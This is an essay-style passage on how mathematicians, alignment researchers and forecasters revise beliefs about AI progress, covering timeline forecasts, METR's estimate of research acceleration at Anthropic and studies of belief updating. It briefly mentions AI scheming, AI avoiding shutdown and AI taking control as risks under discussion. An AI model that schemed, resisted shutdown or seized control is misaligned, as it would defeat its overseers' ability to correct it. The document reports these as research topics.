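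Tao had made a similar argument in a lecture in July. He expected proofs to become abundant, and wanted mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "digestion", meaning explaining and checking results and finding the right proof for each. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose a similar change to hiring, so that talks, discussion and mentoring count as well as papers. McBurnett notes that Etingof has been a part-time consultant to Anthropic since July.

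The LEAP panellists who said that the current kind of AI could not do creative work at this level are a different case, because they made a forecast and it failed. Any of them who now says that proving theorems was never the hard part has moved the standard. Nobody has followed up with them, so it is unknown how many have done this. Gowers is easier to judge because he said in May that a proof with a major new idea, produced without human intervention, would have disturbed him. Alpöge describes the Riemann argument as full of new ideas, several of them Claude's, but he also says that he steered the work to the right starting point. His account matches most of what Gowers described, except that a human intervened.

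Some claims about understanding are forecasts. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as finding proofs. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that even correct proofs do not justify this prediction. The objection is fair because a proof of an old conjecture is weak evidence of the ability to pose a good new one.

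There is now some evidence, though, on how well AI can explain proofs. Within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein directed several AI systems in writing a 265-page guide, which he says still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because AI tends to spend too long on trivial steps and rush through the interesting ones.

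### Beyond machine checking

American geologists accepted continental drift about a year after they had the decisive measurements. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof in a day. They took longer to revise their expectations of AI, roughly six months from mid-May, which *AI versus mathematics?* (Plus Maths, 2026) gives as the start of the turmoil. They had no rival theory to give up, and checking the proof required no new instruments.

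Even in mathematics, the proof checker Lean can confirm only that a theorem follows from the axioms. It can't show who found the argument, how much a human guided the search, or how many other attempts failed. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, people argued heatedly about how much of the work was human, and no proof checker could settle the question.

Outside mathematics, there is often no formal proof for a computer to check. Nobody has formally defined good medical advice or a well-run laboratory, so experts have to agree on how to judge an AI's work before they can agree on how good it is. They may also have to wait months for the outcome, or misjudge it, as METR's programmers did. Mathematicians' quick agreement is therefore a poor guide to how soon doctors, lawyers or managers will agree about AI in their own work, even if the systems are just as good at it.

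## Whether alignment researchers update better

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems do what people intend, and many chose the subject because they expected very capable systems soon. Some say they anticipated the progress of the 2020s when most of the field did not. Critics reply that people who expect rapid progress will look far-sighted in any decade when it happens, whether or not they respond to evidence. They also suspect that alignment researchers predict similar dates for advanced AI because they cite one another.

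Two of the best-documented forecasters started with long timelines and shortened them by decades. AI Futures Project has published the past forecasts of its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, and of Eli Lifland. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070, later than the 2061 date conference authors gave for HLMI in 2016. His median was about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022 and 2038 in January 2024. The conference authors' date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022.

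This is evidence of updating, but it is weaker than it looks. The 2070 figure is a guess based on Kokotajlo's 30% chance by 2040, and his 2030 date was for a "point of no return", not for AGI. People also look up Kokotajlo's and Lifland's old forecasts because the two became known for expecting AI early. If someone had shifted just as far towards expecting a technology that never arrived, nobody would have published a history of their forecasts. Lifland himself was wary of the community in 2021, when he assumed that interest in AI safety selects for people with short timelines.

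### The fire alarm argument

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky explained why most researchers would react late. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10% of the time. People look at one another to judge whether something is an emergency, and since everyone is trying to look calm, they conclude that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm helps more by making it socially acceptable to leave than by proving that there is a fire.

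Yudkowsky argued that no AI result would work as an alarm, because experts often think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was about 10% likely, and he ran the first one three years later. Experts judge a problem by how hard it is with the tools they have. Yudkowsky asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. One panellist named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models passed 80% in 2019, within a year of the deadline.

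Yudkowsky's examples all come from technologies that worked, so they can't show how often specialists are right to say "decades away", but they do show that the phrase carries little information. If specialists say it about 90% of technologies that are five years off and 99% of those that are decades off, hearing it multiplies the odds of a long wait by only 1.1. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, it is not evidence that the technology is near.

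The survey record only partly fits his account. Someone filling in a questionnaire alone has little reason to fear looking foolish, so the conference authors whose forecast dates barely moved before ChatGPT must have been unconvinced as well as embarrassed. The large shift afterwards fits his account better. ChatGPT came as close to an alarm as anything has, since every researcher knew that all the others had seen it.

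### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028, and other members of the team had later medians. The team kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year. The most likely year in a forecast often falls before the median because the forecast can include dates far in the future but none in the past.

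The group has since published regular updates, using three milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher makes the company's human researchers unnecessary too.
- AGI, in the group's usage, is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

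| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Their first model of AI progress |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | A new model |
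| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The group moved to later dates mainly because it corrected its own modelling. An outside critic found mistakes in the first model, and Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 and agreed to fix most of them. They then built a new model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements to the modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The main improvement was to assume that, until AI can do all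 the coding, it speeds up AI research less than the first model had assumed.

Measurements drove most of the move back to earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that new models and a revised version of METR's test made time horizons seem to double faster. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. He also came to think that a given time horizon implied more ability, and after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

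By August the group had two more ways to forecast automated coding, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report that all the methods gave similar dates, which they found encouraging. But the same three people chose the settings for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they expected.

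Then METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

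### Tracking evidence or chasing noise

Forecasts that lengthen by three years and then reverse within two look like noise, the pattern that Augenblick and Rabin associate with overreaction. But the revisions in the table all went in one direction until early 2026 and in the other direction afterwards, and long runs like these are more typical of people who respond to news too slowly. Seven rows are too few to tell which description fits.

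A three-year swing in the median is also small compared with the group's stated uncertainty, which spans more than a century. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland's corresponding dates were 2028 and 2165.

Medians are a poor guide, so it helps to convert one revision into probabilities. In August Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Drawing a straight line between those points puts his probability at about 18% by the end of 2027. A superhuman AI researcher is harder to build, so his probability of one by then can't have been higher. By November he put it above 50%. Someone who gives a claim an 18% chance should expect to raise that to 50% at most 36% of the time, so the jump was surprising but not a sign of irrationality.

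Whether he jumped too far depends on how reliable METR's estimate is. The model gave a 4% chance that the speed-up would happen, but in November the group learned only that METR thought it had. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on the old model and 10% on a rival that gave such a speed-up a 40% chance. If she were certain that the speed-up was real, the likelihood ratio would be 10 and her probability for the rival would rise to 53%. Now suppose METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if the speed-up is that large, and 15% of the time if it is smaller. The report is then 18% likely under the old model and 41% likely under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 2.3 and her probability for the rival rises to only 21%.

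In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues treated the speed-up as known, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher then became February 2027. But those futures were rare, extreme runs of a model that had just failed for reasons the group could not work out. Simple trend lines gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and they are a better basis for the forecast because they do not depend on those runs.

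Zvi Mowshowitz, who had expected fast progress, thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many people should have made the same revision months earlier, because the AI companies had been saying much the same thing.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the staff use its models for free.

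The published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR settled on a speed-up of about 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

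METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have sped up progress by 1.7 or 1.8 times, depending on whether one multiplies or adds the causes. The group's revision depends heavily on this figure, and outsiders can't check it. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so some readers might not have drawn METR's conclusion from it.

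Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. One reason to trust it is its record. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Both reviews show that METR will contradict a company that gives it access. METR's team also hadn't expected much acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), and people are less likely to fool themselves into a result they did not expect.

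Trusting Anthropic's public statements would have been a mistake in this case. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version, read by METR, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

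Outsiders had also distrusted Anthropic for the opposite reason. In the spring its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, thought a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. He says in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that believing it would radically shorten his timelines. He had good grounds for doubt, since programmers in a METR study had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

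Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, has estimated how productive the staff would have to be if METR is right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from computing power as well as better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, then

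speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

and researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises her rough figure to ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra calls the METR report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. By her calculation, Greenblatt discounted the staff's claims too heavily, although the staff were using weaker models in the spring than in October. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But he accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Scores from unreleased models made the acceleration clear, so outsiders who missed it misjudged the evidence they had and also lacked some of it.

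### Leaning on one another

The people who responded to METR's report are close colleagues. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with her calculations, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Greenblatt thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave that prediction about a 6% chance. The group's forecasts already relied on METR's time horizons before the report. When they all shortened their timelines in November, they were mostly responding to that one report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it.

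Some of the group's past revisions came from the people around them rather than from evidence. Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and recalls doing so at least partly because of "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Time with well-informed people can be a good reason to update, because they may know things you don't. It can also produce agreement without any new information. Suppose three forecasters have medians of 2028, 2034 and 2040, and each moves halfway towards the average. Their medians are now 2031, 2034 and 2037, so the range has halved although nobody has learned anything about AI. An outsider who takes the narrower range as a sign of certainty will be overconfident.

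Deference can also lengthen timelines. In August 2026 Kokotajlo calculated that the speed-up from AI coding tools, minus one, was doubling about every 3.6 months. He used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower. In the group's simplest model, the speed-up has to rise from 2 to 20 before AI replaces the programmers, so the speed-up minus one has to double about 4.2 times (log₂ 19). That would take until May 2028 if each doubling takes five months, and until around the end of November 2027 if each takes 3.6. Deferring to his colleagues made his forecast about six months later, three months before METR's report moved it in the other direction.

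The group also gives some weight to AI company researchers who predict full automation soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one will arrive by then, so the prediction must be slightly more likely to be right because some of them do expect it. The argument is sound, but the weight should be small because companies attract people who believe in what they are building.

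### How much safety researchers disagree

Surveys show that people who work on AI risk broadly agree on when AGI will arrive, but agree much less on the risk itself. At the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields allowed their answers to be published. Half of their median dates for AGI fell between about 2032 and 2037. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of conference authors, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from around 2045 to after 2120.

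The summit's narrow range doesn't prove that its members copied one another, since they answered more than two years later and about a milestone closer to doing 90% of tasks than to doing all of them. The range also doesn't reflect how unsure each person was. Kokotajlo's single forecast spanned 168 years, so a group can agree on the median while every member remains deeply unsure. By November the AI Futures Project's dates were well ahead of most of those given at the summit, so the community doesn't share a single date.

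Estimates of danger vary far more. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and the average was 40% because some people gave very high figures. Those who think the problem most urgent may have been the most likely to reply.

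The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included people from outside the community. Excluding seven answers of zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Months of debate among the participants had little effect on these differences.

In Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025, people with short timelines were no more accurate than others. Lifland admits that in 2022 he, like the rest of the crowd, "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. In August 2026, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario. It had also wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then.

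If alignment researchers have an advantage, it is in long-range forecasts, where people with short timelines were closer to the truth than the conference authors were. Those are also the forecasts where it is hardest to tell good judgement from a lucky prior.

### Changing their minds about alignment

If alignment researchers only reinforced their own views, they would only ever decide that alignment is harder than they had thought. Revisions towards greater danger are easy to find. Around 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, because he thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he decided that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, and he later wrote at length about his mistake. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate of catastrophe. After METR's report, Christiano warned that AI systems might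 be able to take control within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Part of his change of view is about timelines, since less time leaves fewer chances to solve the problem however hard it is.

Some researchers have moved the other way. Alex Turner was the lead author of a 2021 paper proving that, for most goals, the best strategy tends to keep many options open. People cited it as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power. Turner later changed his mind about what his own result showed, which is harder to do publicly than changing one's mind about someone else's. He wished he could withdraw the paper because readers were treating a theorem about perfect strategies as a forecast of how trained systems behave.

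Alignment researchers disagreed about whether GPT-4 was reassuring evidence. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-4 could judge fairly well whether an outcome was good by ordinary human standards. He interpreted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier writings to mean that this would be very hard to achieve, and thought its staff should have become more optimistic. Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them. They therefore saw GPT-4's ability as little evidence either way, while Barnett saw it as strong evidence for optimism. They could not settle the disagreement because nobody had written down a probability for this result before GPT-4 appeared.

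Greenblatt tried to avoid this problem. In January 2025 he estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI research would scheme (pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing other aims) if developers trained them in the usual way. He then listed observations that would raise or lower this figure. Readers can compare his later estimates with that list to see whether he lowers the figure as readily as he raises it.

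## What makes updating faster without making it worse

Greenblatt wrote his list so that others could later check how he responded to the evidence. People have proposed several other ways to keep researchers responsive to new results, and psychologists have tested some of them, mostly on other psychologists.

### Repeating the experiment

Psychologists have often had reason to revise their beliefs, because many well-known findings did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Three large projects repeated 51 prominent studies and confirmed about 55% of them. Replication corrects a field only if its members believe the new results. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) measured how much psychologists' beliefs changed.

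McDiarmid asked psychologists, from graduate students upwards, to read short summaries of up to three social psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the chance that it was more than trivial, meaning a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation between the experiment's two groups. A year or more later, after the replications were finished, the same people read the results and gave new estimates. He analysed the answers of 1,096 people.

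To work out how far each of them should have moved, he turned the two original answers into a bell curve and combined it with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise:

combined estimate = (prior estimate / s₁² + replication result / s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the person's belief and s₂ is the standard error of the replication. In McDiarmid's example, someone expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which makes s₁ about 0.145. The replication finds an effect of 0.05, with s₂ also 0.05. The person should give the replication about 89% of the weight, which moves their estimate to 0.07 and lowers their confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 from 85% to 27%.

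| Direction in which the replication pointed | Average probability before | Average probability after | Average under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Up | 68% | 80% | 97% |

Psychologists updated in the right direction, but by much less than they should have. Those who should have lost confidence treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 31 as if the ratio were a little over 4, and those who should have gained confidence treated a ratio of about 18 as if it were 2. These figures are rough because they come from averages, but they show a larger underreaction than the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their laboratory task, on which a ratio of 31 has the effect of about 9.

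The benchmark assumes the reader fully trusts the replication. Someone who thinks the second team changed something important should update less. McDiarmid therefore looked separately at cases where participants rated the replication high in quality and very close to the original. They still ended at 17% where Bayes' rule gave 4%, and at 83% where it gave 98%. The bell curve is another weakness, since a person may think an effect is either real or absent, with little in between.

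Self-interest doesn't explain much of the shortfall. Participants generally did not become more critical of a replication's methods after an unwelcome result. Those who rated themselves experts on confirmation bias updated no more than anyone else, so teaching people about the bias may not fix slow updating. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more.

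Replication is harder in AI because the systems being tested keep changing. By the time METR tried to repeat its trial with programmers, many no longer wanted to work without AI. According to *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, it is unlikely that anyone will ever repeat those measurements, although there is a growing feeling that newer tools make developers at least 50% faster.

### Designing the test with an opponent

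Scientists who disagree often run different experiments and then find fault with each other's. In 2001, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed an alternative, which he named adversarial collaboration. His *Adversarial Collaboration* describes it as "a good-faith effort to conduct debates by carrying out joint research". The opponents agree on a method and, ideally, write down their conflicting predictions before they see any data.

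One of the longest attempts concerned working memory, the small amount of information people can hold in mind while doing something else. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint work by three groups with rival theories. In Robert Logie's theory, separate brain systems handle remembering letters and doing mental arithmetic, so doing both at once should impair neither if each task is within a person's ability. In Nelson Cowan's theory and a third, by Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos, the two tasks compete for attention, so both should suffer.

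The groups asked people to remember a string of letters for ten seconds while checking simple sums. They first adjusted each task until the person got about 80% right when doing it alone. When people did the two together, their memory for the letters got worse and their arithmetic hardly changed, so each theory was right about one task and wrong about the other. In a second experiment, with people aged 18 to 81, combining the tasks lowered older people's scores more than younger people's, which only Cowan's theory had predicted. But his theory had also predicted that older people would be worse at giving one task priority, and they were not.

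The three groups still describe their differences as "rather entrenched", but they accept the same data. Each has adjusted its theory to fit those data, so their predictions have become more alike. Cowan and colleagues think this is the realistic benefit. Senior researchers will seldom abandon a theory they have held for decades, but scientists outside the dispute can now judge it from results that all three groups accept.

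Other collaborations have had similar results. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not revised their views enough. Nearly all would do it again, though everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. An arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone entirely change their mind, but thought no result so far had justified it. If both sides usually turn out to be partly right, small revisions may be correct. Isch and colleagues relied on people's recollections, so they couldn't check whether the revisions were correct as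 McDiarmid could.

The Forecasting Research Institute did record probabilities when it tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). It recruited eleven people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

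The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that five-point fall. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously since GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the obstacle to updating.

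One of the best questions anyone found for narrowing the disagreement was whether an outside evaluator, ARC Evals (now METR), would report by 2030 that AI systems had certain abilities to act on their own, such as avoiding shutdown in the wild. The institute calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The two groups mostly disagreed about things that nobody will observe before 2030, such as whether very capable systems would acquire dangerous goals and how well society would respond. They were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%.

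### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Conditional forecasts are an easier way to find such questions. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event, then estimates it again assuming a particular test result. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 8 people experienced in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters.

They asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

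| Assumption | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption closed most of the gap, and only one side had to change its view. Some other tests would have helped very little. Beating people at RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks that take about a day, would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected AI to do so by 2027. Naming a result in advance is useful only if someone doubts it will happen.

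The superforecasters' move from 8% to 18% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. It also means their forecast has to fall if the result doesn't come. If they gave the month-long projects a 30% chance, for example, their forecast without that result would have to be about 3.7%, because 0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% is 8%. A commitment to update is therefore incomplete if it leaves out what would lower the estimate.

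The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. METR and the institute also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within one year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it would mean that. The medians are fragile because there were only eighteen participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude.

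Saying in advance how one will respond to evidence helps only if people stick to the plan and the planned response is about right. McDiarmid tested both by asking a randomly chosen group to predict how they would react to six possible replication results. People whose confidence should have fallen predicted an average of 31% and ended at 28%. Those whose confidence should have risen predicted 70% and ended at 80%. On average, both groups updated at least as much as they had predicted, but still too little, since Bayes' rule gave 5% and 97%. A written commitment stops people from inventing excuses afterwards, but it does little for someone who underrates the evidence from the start.

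Governments could make commitments of this kind too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends that planners decide in advance what would trigger a reassessment. It suggests that officials who assume AGI is far off reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Only the companies have good data on the second trigger, so officials who relied on it would need someone inside a company to report when it was met.

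### Keeping score

Forecasting tournaments give people who forecast politics and economics some of the quick feedback that weather forecasters get. In the Good Judgment Project, which US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to different ways of working. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved accuracy, measured by the Brier score, by 6% to 11%. A 10% gain is about the difference between a calibrated forecaster who always says 72% and one who always says 76%. Practice also helped. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, reports that teams consistently beat individuals.

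Those gains came from questions that mostly settled within months. Long-range AI forecasts offer much less practice, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. General forecasting skill also doesn't replace knowledge of a subject. The most accurate group of participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

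Nobody appears to have run a randomised test of whether scoring AI experts' forecasts improves their later ones. The record so far is discouraging. In September 2025 the institute published its finding that forecasters had underestimated AI on three benchmarks, and over the following months the LEAP panel's forecasts for a programming test and for time horizons still looked too low. Panellists may not have read the earlier scores, or may have drawn no lesson from them.

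It is easier to learn from a wrong forecast when the forecaster has written down her reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at why people had guessed 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles. Some had called the test hard without extending the existing trend. Others had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, for fear of seeming to have built a hacking tool. A forecaster can correct the first mistake on her next question about any benchmark. The second was about how companies behave, and her score alone would not show which mistake she had made.

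Raising all AI forecasts because of the benchmarks would have led to poor predictions about a biology trial. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to try tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It let a randomly chosen group use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete the three most important tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

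| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups are uncertain. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had predicted benchmark results more accurately than the superforecasters. Predicting test scores is different from predicting what beginners can do with a chatbot in a laboratory, and practice on one may not help with the other.

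Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later they gave the forecasters the trial's results, and 65 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems a small response to a large surprise, but it may be right, because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question is about 2028.

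The forecasters' answers about future trials are harder to defend. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Yet before the trial, their median forecast was that 27% would succeed with AI, and their median estimate of the risk was only 0.3%. Part of the mismatch may arise because they had also expected more than 5% to succeed without AI, and because the medians can come from different people. Even so, it suggests that many forecasters had not connected their view of what AI can do with their view of the danger.

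AI systems may help speed up updating, because they can revise thousands of forecasts a day and have no career at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems now roughly match the median superforecaster on the institute's own test. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in its forecasters, objects that the comparison left out the discussion and revision that superforecasters normally do. Without these, the test gives little evidence of who updates better.

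### Inside access and freedom to move

Forecasters outside the leading AI companies work from old information, because the companies use their strongest models for months before releasing them. Published benchmarks don't solve this, because models often reach the ceiling on the leading ones within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note. They want independent bodies to keep producing new tests and companies to track how far AI has automated their own research. A company may hesitate to share such figures on its own, since that could help its rivals and invite regulation, so Sarma and colleagues suggest agreements that bind the whole industry.

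METR's work at Anthropic is the main example of an outside evaluator with access of this kind, and it led several well-informed forecasters to revise their views within weeks. It is not known whether this made their forecasts more accurate. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, and when a whole community relies on one report, any error in it spreads to everyone. To test whether such reports help, the organisers of a forecasting panel could give a new evaluation to a random half of the members, ask both halves the same questions, and score their answers a year later.

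Access can also correct exaggerated fears. Active Site used some models without their usual biosecurity safeguards, which the public could not have done. The forecasters who saw its results mostly lowered their estimates of the risk or left them unchanged.

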